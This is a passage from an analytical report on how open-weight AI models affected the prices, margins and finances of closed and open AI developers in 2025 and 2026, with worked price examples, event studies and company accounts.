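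### How an open rival limits the price

When many hosts sell the same open model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed developer can charge more than that only if customers think its model is better:

highest closed price = cost of running the open model + value of the closed model's lead

In the earlier example, an open model costs $0.10 a task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a closed one succeeds 95% of the time. If each failure costs the customer $18, the five-point lead is worth $0.90 a task, so the customer will pay up to $1.00 for the closed model. Then someone releases an open model that costs the same to run and succeeds 93% of the time. The lead is now worth $0.36, and the most the closed developer can charge is $0.46. If it releases a new model that succeeds 98% of the time, it can charge $1.00 again, but its old model still can't sell for more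 than $0.46. A developer that keeps improving its models can therefore hold its top price steady while the price of any fixed level of quality falls.

Closed developers' lead includes more than accuracy. Taboga points out that their customers also get tools, reliable service and a contract they can enforce, and that they would have to pay to switch. If switching would take $36,000 of engineering and a customer expects to run 100,000 tasks, the closed developer can charge another $0.36 per task. Some customers switch anyway. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

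In July 2026, running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, which scored slightly higher and generated text more than twice as fast. Customers who knew this and still chose Fable must have thought its advantages were worth paying more than twice as much.

An open rival can raise a closed model's price, because some customers gain more than others from using the closed model instead of the open one. Suppose a closed model costs $0.20 a task to run. Sixty customers with easy work would pay up to $1.50 a task, and forty with hard work would pay up to $2.50. With no rival, the developer does best by charging $1.50 and serving everyone, for a profit of $130 if each customer runs one task. Then an open model appears at $0.10 a task. It is worth $1.30 to customers with easy work but only $0.50 to those with hard work. To keep everyone,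 the developer would have to cut its price to $0.30 and would make only $10. It makes $76 if it instead raises its price to $2.10 and serves only the customers with hard work.

The closed price has risen by 40%, even though the open model cut the developer's profit and left customers as a group better off. Customers with easy work gain $1.20 a task, while those with hard work pay $0.60 more. A high price for the best closed model is therefore weak evidence that open models have no effect. A developer in this position would also want to sell a second, cheaper model to the customers it lost, as OpenAI and Google both do.

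### A formal model of openness and price

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, first released in 2025, November 2026 version) treats openness as a choice that a developer makes together with its price. The paper's economic model has one developer, one company that builds an app on the developer's AI model, and a rival developer that arrives later. Openness ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. Greater openness makes the first developer's AI model cheaper to adapt, so the app company uses it more. But published tools and know-how also make the rival's AI model cheaper to adapt later.

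The app company also learns from using the first model, and in the basic version that experience is useless with the rival's. It stays with the first developer when

*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is how much it used the model, *k* is how strongly each unit of use lowers its later costs, and *η* is the model's openness. The paper's example values give three different strategies as *k* rises:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Fee before the rival arrives | Openness (maximum 1.5) | What happens when the rival arrives |
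|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | The app company leaves |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | It stays, and its fee falls to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | It stays, and its fee remains 0.5 |

When the customer benefits little from experience with a model, the developer doesn't try to keep the customer and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, the developer publishes less to make leaving harder. When it matters more still, the developer charges little at first to get the customer used to its model. A law requiring full openness can backfire in this last case, because the developer can no longer keep the customer and so charges the high fee from the start. The customer may then invest less in its app. This harm can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models.

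The results depend on the strong assumptions that only two fees are possible, the rival always charges the low one, and both AI models are equally capable. The fee falls after the rival arrives because Xu and colleagues assume the rival is cheap, so their work can't show whether open models lower prices in practice. It does show that a low price may be a way to tie customers in rather than a response to competition. On a gateway, where customers can change models in one line of code, *k* is presumably small for many of them. Their economic model would then predict high fees for as long as a developer can charge them.

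### Closed prices in 2025 and 2026

Each price in the table is the sum of the input and output prices per million tokens. The January 2025 and July 2026 prices come from Taboga, and the closed-model prices for September come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026). Those for early 2026 come from Chen and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models.

| Date | Leading OpenAI model | Leading Anthropic model | A leading open model |
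|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1-preview, $75 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $18 | DeepSeek R1, $2.74 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2, $15.75 | Claude Opus 4.6, $30 | Kimi K2.5, $3.60 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $35 | Claude Fable 5, $60 | Kimi K3, $18 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, $60 | Claude Fable 5.1, $60 | Kimi K3, $18 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, $48 | Claude Fable 5.2, $48 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, $12 |

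DeepSeek R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and science at about a twenty-seventh of o1-preview's price. A year later, OpenAI's leading model was 79% cheaper, which is consistent with open models pushing down the prices of closed ones. But during 2026 the price of OpenAI's leading model tripled and Anthropic's rose by 60%, even after both companies cut prices in the autumn. Moonshot's top price also more than tripled. The price gap between the best open and closed models is much smaller than in January 2025, partly because the best open models now cost more. The newer models are also far more capable, so these price rises are not for the same product.

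Prices fell much further for models below the top tier. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models about an hour and a half apart. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) described the releases as part of a price war. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. Both cost half the promotional prices of their GPT-5.6 versions, according to *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model, at $5 and $30. If the new Sol is at least as good, as OpenAI says, the price of that quality fell by about two thirds in just over two months. One developer who criticised the release pointed out that it scored lower than its predecessor on a coding test.

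Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5, and its price for cached text was 60% lower. The company says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run. The lower prices can account for most of that saving on agent work. If Opus 5 charged a tenth of its input price for cached text, the cost of the agent mix used earlier fell by a third, from $1.35 to $0.90 per million tokens. Anthropic also says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much, on most tasks.

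Moonshot's K3.1 Pro went on sale a month later at the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, a third lower than K3's. Closed models can evidently push down the prices of open ones too.

Some closed developers have also released open models. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google offers the Gemma family. These companies give up little profit if competition has already removed most of it from cheaper models, and they can still charge for their best models and related services. Nvidia has even less reason to protect model prices. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst called Rolfes says Nvidia can offer strong open models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Meta, by contrast, gave away its Llama models through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable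 weights.

### Other reasons for prices to fall

Both Chinese reports on the September cuts attribute them to pressure from Chinese open models. Customers were looking at cheaper options. In June, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were both helping businesses contain costs.

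But OpenAI also had other reasons to cut prices. It said better caching and more efficient inference had lowered its costs, and 凤凰网 reports that it wanted to revive growth after a slow start to the year. Anthropic was trying to win customers before selling shares to the public. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | Which closed prices should fall | When |
|---|---|---|
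| Open rivals | Those of models about as good as a new open one | Around the open release |
| Cheaper computing | Those of most models, along with open prices | Gradually |
| Other closed developers | Those of models about as good as a rival's, even if no open model is close | Around the rival's release |

The autumn price cuts on the top models look more like the result of competition between closed developers than of pressure from open models. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 and $50. By late November their successors both cost $8 and $40, although the best open model was 19 points behind Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. Cheaper computing may have contributed, but it wouldn't by itself lead two companies to the same price.

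Open rivals probably matter more to the prices of the cheapest closed models. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have similar prices, and if OpenAI charged several times as much for Luna, DeepSeek's model would be an obvious alternative for many customers. They could also choose a cheap Google model, so open models aren't the only limit on Luna's price.

DeepSeek's own price changes fit less well with the idea that open models push down the prices of closed ones. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, and describes this as the first rise in an open model's list price. If DeepSeek's prices had been the main thing keeping OpenAI's down, the increase would have given OpenAI room to charge more, but OpenAI halved the price of Luna five weeks later. This is only weak evidence against the influence of open models, because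 DeepSeek reversed some of its increase in September and OpenAI may have planned its cut months earlier.

Lower costs must also explain most of the long fall in prices. Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, which means the price fell by about two-thirds a year. The starting date is approximate, because 45 months before September 2026 was December 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

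Competition can push a seller's price down only as far as the cost of running the model. If early sellers charged five times their computing costs and today's sellers make no margin at all, competition explains a fivefold fall, and the rest must come from a twelvefold fall in costs. Narrower margins could explain the whole fall only if the first sellers had a margin of 98%. Better chips, more efficient software and smaller models that do the same work all lowered costs. Open developers probably contributed by publishing methods that others could copy, but Mozilla doesn't estimate how much of the fall each cause explains.

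### Lower bills without lower prices

Customers can pay less on average even if no model gets cheaper. In July 2026, the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% because customers changed which models they used. Vercel calculated that the average would have stayed about the same if they had kept June's mix of models.

The average price per token can fall even when no model's price changes. If half of all tokens cost $2.00 per million and half cost $0.20, the average is $1.10 per million. If the cheaper model's share then rises from 50% to 58%, the average falls 13%, to $0.96.

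Open models caused some of this shift, since their share of tokens rose by seven percentage points, but customers also moved to OpenAI's cheapest closed model. Vercel thinks customers first decide how capable a model they need for a task, then compare prices among models that meet that need. That would mean DeepSeek competes with Google's and OpenAI's cheap models but hardly at all with Claude Opus. Vercel concludes that models do compete on price, but in the least lucrative part of the market.

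That is probably right about July, but Vercel's calculation would miss the usual way closed developers lower prices, which is to release a new model that is cheaper or better. They rarely change the price of an existing model. When customers move to the new model, Vercel counts this as a change in their mix of models. If everyone had moved from a $5 model to an equally good $4 replacement, Vercel would have recorded no price cut. The calculation also misses private discounts because it uses list prices.

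### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If open models threaten closed developers' prices, investors should expect those companies to make less money. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but markets reacted only several days later, so Taboga measured the change from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January. For K3, released on 16 July 2026, he measured the change from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

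| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| OpenAI, futures | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic, futures | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

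After R1, companies that supply computing lost the most. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million to train the base model, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best closed models but much less of a bargain than R1. It replaced Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as the best open model, and other Chinese developers lost the most. This fits the theory that a new model should do the most damage to its closest substitutes.

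The losses for OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller, but this may be weak evidence that investors didn't see K3 as a serious threat to them. Neither company had public shares, so the figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders may be able to move the price.

Comparisons with large companies are also difficult. If an AI developer made up 5% of a conglomerate's value and lost 35% of its own, the conglomerate's shares would fall by less than 2%. Alibaba's small loss therefore doesn't mean that its Qwen models were unaffected by K3.

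Taboga reports these changes without adjusting them for the rest of the market. Event studies normally subtract the change that investors would have expected anyway:

adjusted change = change in the share price − (usual sensitivity to the market × change in the market)

Nvidia's adjusted losses would be 15.5% after R1 and 3.1% after K3 if its stock normally moved one for one with the S&P 500. It tends to move more than the market, so the adjusted losses would be somewhat smaller. Even a careful adjustment couldn't remove the effects of other events in those few days. Companies were reporting earnings both times, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga therefore treats the results as descriptive and doesn't claim that either release caused the price changes.

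A drop in a developer's share price also doesn't show whether investors expect it to cut prices, lose customers or spend more on research to stay ahead, since any of these would lower its profit. Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so the fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips was mistaken, at least over that period.

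### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic's accounts give a more direct view of its margins. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it must publish before selling shares to the American public. According to ChatGPT's analysis of the filing, presented in Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), Anthropic spent more than $2 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but less than 50 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Such a fall would be surprising if open models had been sharply reducing Anthropic's margins. But some computing costs, such as training, don't rise with every sale, so computing would probably have taken a smaller share of revenue as the company grew even if competition had forced some prices down.

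Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If its average price had been 8.4% lower, with the same sales volume and costs, it would have made no operating profit. High prices per token therefore don't mean the company has much room to cut them across the board.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to the cost of computing capacity rented at short notice. A company that has to rent extra capacity to serve existing customers gains little from cutting prices to attract more, which may be another reason Anthropic's best models stayed expensive.

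Growth also slowed that quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. This again suggests competition from a closed rival, though it is one commentator's judgement.

Anthropic's warnings to investors fit the theory of a lead that needs constant renewal. *Anthropic招股书曝光* (吕, 2026) reports that in a draft filing leaked in September, the company said its growth depended on continually releasing new models. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and some large customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending. Such customers can credibly threaten to move to a cheaper model, so they are the most likely to get unlisted discounts. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the final version also warns that stricter regulation in the West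 could let competitors elsewhere grow faster. Those competitors would include the Chinese companies behind most leading open models, but the warning is about regulation, not prices.

OpenAI has published no equivalent filing. It has said it is unlikely to go public before 2027, so outsiders can't yet compare the two companies' margins.

### How to measure the effect

The best available method would be to compare closed prices before and after each major open release, separately for models of different quality. An open release should mainly affect closed models of about the same ability, while cheaper computing should affect the others too:

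effect of the release = price change for closed models it matches − price change for other closed models

The estimated effect of Kimi K3 on closed models' prices depends heavily on which models are compared. On a mix of three input tokens to one output token, the price of OpenAI's Sol model fell 64%, from $11.25 per million tokens in July to $4.00 after 22 September. The price of Anthropic's leading Fable model, which K3 hadn't quite matched, didn't change between those dates, which suggests that K3 had a very large effect on Sol's price. But OpenAI cut Sol and Luna by the same 50% from their promotional prices, even though K3 was never a close rival to the much cheaper Luna, and comparing those two models suggests K3 had no effect. Neither comparison is reliable, because Fable's price depends on Astra's, and Luna had its own open competitor in DeepSeek.

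A better study would cover many open releases. It would track the cheapest closed model that reaches a fixed score on the same tests, because closed developers replace models more often than they reprice them. It would use the prices customers actually paid and record when closed rivals released models, so that a price cut made in response to OpenAI wasn't attributed to Moonshot. It would also check whether prices were already falling before each open release. Surprise releases would provide the best evidence, because developers often know when a release is coming and may cut prices in advance.

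## Whether open models can stay cheap

Open models that are already out will probably stay cheap, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can keep running them. The supply of new open models is less secure. Hosts pay for computing but not for training, and the two open developers that publish accounts, Z.ai and MiniMax, both lost money in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai raised prices that year, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest top model.

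### Who pays for training

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026. Four weeks later, the price comparison *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers selling access to it. One of them, Morph, charged $0.023 per million input tokens and $0.424 per million output tokens, compared with DeepSeek's off-peak prices of $0.15 and $0.60. That made Morph 53% cheaper on a mix of three input tokens to one output token, and 28% cheaper on the agent mix used earlier.

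Morph can do this because it only has to cover the first part of a developer's costs:

developer's break-even price = cost of running the model + (research and overheads / tokens sold)

A developer that raises its price much to pay for research will lose customers to hosts that don't. It can keep the increase small by selling a huge number of tokens, but at DeepSeek's prices even a huge number brings in little revenue. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 80 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). On the agent mix, that many tokens cost about $2.1 million at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, and other hosts presumably received some of that money. The same tokens would have cost $130 million at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Z.ai, which has much lower revenue than DeepSeek, spent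 about $12 million a week on research in the first half of the year.

Vercel's records show the same problem. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July, but its share of spending barely changed that month.

### Selling access to one's own model

Z.ai's accounts, which it has to publish because its shares trade in Hong Kong, show how far API sales are from covering the cost of new models. The table gives the main figures from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), converted from yuan.

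| First half of 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 |
| Cost of sales, mostly computing for customers | 105 |
| Research and development | 317 |
| Selling and administration | 42 |
| Loss, after other items | 308 |

With the same sales volume and costs, Z.ai would have needed prices about 3.3 times as high to break even. If it had kept its gross margin at 26% instead of raising prices, it would have needed nearly ten times the revenue.

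Z.ai's finances are improving, though it still spends far more on research than it earns in gross profit. Revenue was five times what it had been a year earlier, and the API business's gross margin rose from roughly zero to 24.6%. Research cost 16.7 times gross profit in the first half of 2025 and 8.5 times in the first half of 2026. Z.ai also reports that by late August it was processing more than 40 times as many tokens as in January, so its second-half results may be quite different.

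The other large Chinese startups have also grown quickly, but DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish full accounts.

| Developer | Revenue | Profitability | Recent funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $1 billion a year, at its recent rate | Unpublished | Over $7 billion in June, and a $7.5 billion fundraising reported later |
| Moonshot | $1 billion a year, at the rate estimated for August | Unpublished | Over $3.5 billion in July |
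| Z.ai | $142 million in six months | Loss of $308 million | Share listing in January |
| MiniMax | $117 million in six months | Gross margin of 17.9%, adjusted loss more than doubled | Share sale of about $1.2 billion in July |

The DeepSeek revenue figure comes from The Information. *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that the figure was less than $500 million a few months earlier and attributes part of the growth to the August price rise. The Moonshot estimate comes from Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, and the MiniMax figures come from Sacra and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

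Moonshot sells API access and five tiers of subscription to its Kimi chatbot, and subscribers also get its coding agent, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Subscriptions are harder for hosts to undercut because customers are paying for an app as well as a model. Moonshot's annualized revenue was $300 million in June and, by Sacra's estimate, had more than tripled by August, after Kimi K3 came out. The company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

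### Clouds, chips, investors and governments

A company can also give away a model to sell something else. If training costs $100 million and a cloud company keeps 30 cents of each dollar of server rental as profit, it recovers that cost once the model brings in $333 million of extra rentals. Alibaba, with Qwen, and Amazon, with Ergo, both have clouds that could earn money this way. But customers can take the weights to a rival's cloud, so the owner may not get the rentals. This is less of a risk for Nvidia because many rival clouds use its chips, so it can profit from a free Nemotron model whoever hosts it.

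Investors are paying for much of the rest. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that founder Liang Wenfeng put in a controlling share of DeepSeek's first outside funding, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers. At Z.ai's rate of research spending, $7 billion would last eleven years. DeepSeek's costs are surely higher because it is also building its own computing infrastructure, but the money should pay for several more models.

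Investors' patience depends on how much they think these companies will eventually earn. In October, the stock market valued MiniMax at about ten times its annual revenue, while DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of roughly 75 times revenue and Moonshot had reportedly secured one of 50 times, according to Sacra. At ten times revenue, DeepSeek would be worth about $10 billion instead of $75 billion, and raising $7.5 billion would mean giving up most of the company rather than about a tenth of it.

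Some of the money comes from the Chinese state. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, invested in Moonshot in the spring. The Next Web (2026) describes state-aligned funds, internet companies and private equity investing in a few Chinese developers, and questions whether that can last. A state-owned investor may accept lower returns in exchange for a strong national industry, but it may also influence what the company releases. Switzerland's public consortium, which trained its model on public supercomputers, doesn't need sales.

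### Price rises in 2026

DeepSeek gave the clearest sign of strain when it raised prices on 16 August. The table shows output prices per million tokens, with those for the V4 models taken from *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

| Model | Before 16 August | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4 Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
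| V4.1 Flash, from September | Not yet released | $0.60 | $1.20 |

DeepSeek raised some prices by as much as 1,100%, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026). That figure must be for cached input, because no output price rose nearly as much. If it refers to V4 Pro's peak rate of $0.044 per million tokens, cached input had cost less than half a cent per million. In that case, the price of a million tokens of the agent mix rose from about 6 cents to 11 cents off-peak and 22 cents at peak.

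DeepSeek said the price increase was meant "to allocate resources more reasonably", and Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* links it to a shortage of computing power. A shortage would explain why DeepSeek charges double in busy hours, but it is a weaker explanation for more than doubling the price at night, when machines would otherwise sit idle. DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it probably wanted more revenue from each customer.

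The September release of V4.1 Flash reversed only a little of this price increase for V4 Flash customers. Its off-peak output price is 9% below V4 Flash's August price but more than twice the July price.

Like DeepSeek, the open developer Z.ai has raised its prices. It reports gradual increases in the first half of the year, and its average API price had roughly doubled by late August. It also raised its coding subscription prices. In Vercel's July figures, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 sold for far more than DeepSeek's models.

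Higher prices for stronger models aren't necessarily a bad sign for buyers. Developers use the revenue to pay for research, and customers chose these models when cheaper ones were available. Moonshot also cut its price by a third with K3.1 Pro. Z.ai says GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price, and Franzen lists the larger GLM-5.3 at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. Open developers now seem to sell cheap small models and more expensive large ones, much as OpenAI does.

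### Releases that developers delay, restrict or keep closed

A developer that can't charge enough for an open model can stop publishing the weights. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August at $2 per million input tokens and promised the weights within about a week. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max at $1.50 but didn't release the weights, as it had for earlier Qwen flagships, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Input is cheaper than before, but other hosts can't undercut Alibaba on the new model, so only competition from rival models stops it from raising the price later.

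Moonshot still publishes its weights, but only one to two weeks after a model goes on sale, and large hosts need a separate agreement to sell it. According to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and business in the United States and China, this arrangement is a way to collect money from hosts that Moonshot needs anyway because it can't meet demand alone. Moonshot paused new subscriptions three days after K3's launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

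At Moonshot's prices, K3 cost $6.00 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Running it on a fully loaded rented server cost about $1.30, based on Kummer's measurements. The remaining $4.70 could cover idle time, the host's profit and Moonshot's research. A fee to fund that research would help pay for the next model, but it would also keep K3's price well above the cost of running it.

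Other developers are becoming more open. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires no payment from hosts, and Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to releasing open weights during the summer. The evidence suggests that Chinese developers will place more restrictions on their largest models and keep releasing smaller ones for free.

### What happens if a developer stops

A developer that shuts down its own service can't delete other companies' copies of the weights. The MIT licence has no expiry date and no clause that lets the developer withdraw it. A large host's right to sell Kimi K3 is less secure because it depends on an agreement with Moonshot.

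Other hosts can keep serving an open model cheaply after its developer retires it. On 4 December, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.045 for input and $0.27 for output on OpenRouter, according to the price tracker overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Both prices were less than half of DeepSeek's own off-peak rates. The headline credits DeepSeek with the cut, but the company had stopped serving the model months earlier, so the price must come from other hosts.

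A buyer can count on some host still offering an old model, but not always at its old price. The April version of V4 Pro cost $0.89 and $1.51 on the same day, about twice what DeepSeek charged for it in the spring. DeepSeek may have been selling it for less than other companies could. Prices also change often. Overfeed.news recorded 45 price changes for V4 Flash in 91 days, and the input price was half a cent on 3 October and 44 cents on 20 October.

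The bigger drawback of a halt would be missing out on better models. If open developers stopped releasing models for a year while closed models kept improving at the same rate, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months. Existing open models would still sort messages and summarise calls just as well, but they would fall far behind closed models on difficult work.

### Distillation

Distillation lowers the cost of catching up because a stronger model has already learned to solve problems the weaker one can't. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Without those answers, the developer's model has to find solutions by trial and error.

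Suppose a developer wants solutions to hard problems to train its model on, and each attempt takes 10,000 output tokens. Its own model, at $0.60 per million tokens, costs $0.006 an attempt, but if it succeeds only once in 500 tries, each solution costs $3.00. A frontier model at $40 per million costs $0.40 an attempt, and if it succeeds half the time, each solution costs $0.80. At those rates, the frontier model costs less per solution whenever the developer's model succeeds less than about once in 133 attempts. On easier problems, the developer spends less by using its own model. Distillation lowers research costs but doesn't eliminate them, because the developer still has to pay for the initial training on huge quantities of text.

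On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that, during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

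People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington has an interest in emphasizing distillation, and the developers have an interest in downplaying it.

Chinese companies' own reports give some support to the second view. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 but completed over 50% more of the company's own coding tests after one month of further training. It says one model wrote problems and solutions while another checked them by running the code. These reports don't rule out distillation, since a company would be unlikely to disclose it. But Kimi K3 also beat every closed model at building web pages in blind votes, which would be hard to achieve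 by copying alone.

If distillation matters a great deal, cheap open models depend partly on the customers of closed ones, who pay for the research that open developers learn from. In that case, better blocking of distillation by Anthropic and OpenAI would make the next open models later, weaker or more expensive, but it wouldn't affect models already released.

### Bans, chips and suspensions

American buyers of Chinese models also face a political risk. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. Having a copy of a Chinese model protects a company from the supplier's decisions, but a future ban could still make it illegal to use or sell the model.

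Moonshot's K3 licence may make an American ban easier to enforce. American hosts could previously download a model without dealing with its developer. Interconnected argues that the licence changes the legal relationship between hosts and the developer and brings new risks of a ban. A government can ban contracts with a Chinese company, or payments to it, much more easily than it can stop people copying a file.

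After a ban, American companies could still use open models from elsewhere. Those that had relied on Kimi K3.1 Pro would lose a lot of quality, but those that had used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would lose little, since that model scores only slightly higher than the American Inkling 2 Small on Artificial Analysis' index.

Limits on advanced chips mainly threaten the supply of new Chinese models. An American host can run DeepSeek's weights on Nvidia's best processors even if DeepSeek can't buy them. But DeepSeek still needs chips to train models and to run the service that earns its revenue. Z.ai says it now runs models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and has cut its cost per token by 80% since the start of the year. It claims that these chips are about as good value for coding as mainstream imported ones, but that their limited memory makes very long texts difficult to handle. If that is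 right, chip limits threaten Z.ai's prices less than they did a year ago.

Closed models carry political risk too, and they had the more serious interruption in 2026. During the three-week export-control suspension of Claude Fable 5, customers had no other legal source for the model and couldn't run it themselves. A ban on Chinese models would have a different cause, so a business that depends on AI can reduce both risks by testing a replacement from another country before it needs one.

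### Two forecasts

The optimistic forecast is that growth will pay for training before investors stop funding it. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) finds nearly exponential growth at companies that host open models. One of them, Fireworks, said it processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day with customised models alone. If the ratio of Z.ai's research spending to its gross profit keeps halving each year, the two will be about equal in the first half of 2029. Better chips and software could lower prices in the meantime, and Nvidia, Amazon and governments have reasons to release models even if the startups fail.

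The pessimistic forecast is that open models are cheap because investors are paying for market share, and that the discount will shrink when they want a return. Much of the growth Lambert describes goes to hosts, which don't have to pay DeepSeek. Developers would then keep their best models closed, as Alibaba does, or charge hosts, as Moonshot does. Open models would still exist, but they would be small, old or nearly as expensive as closed ones.

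The developers' accounts should show which forecast is closer. Z.ai and MiniMax have to report their 2026 results by the end of March 2027. A rising gross margin with steady prices would support the optimists, because it would mean costs were falling. If margins rise only because prices do, buyers are starting to pay for the training they had been getting for free. Revenue growth alone is weak evidence, since the August price rise could have doubled DeepSeek's revenue without any increase in use.

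The next generation of large models will be a quicker test. Buyers should watch each company's best model, since small models may stay open and cheap under either forecast. If the successors to Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 cost the same or less, are released with their weights, and stay within a few months of the closed leaders, the present arrangement is holding. If another flagship is released without weights, as Qwen4-Max was, that would be a stronger warning than another price rise, because rival hosts can undercut a high price only if they have the model.
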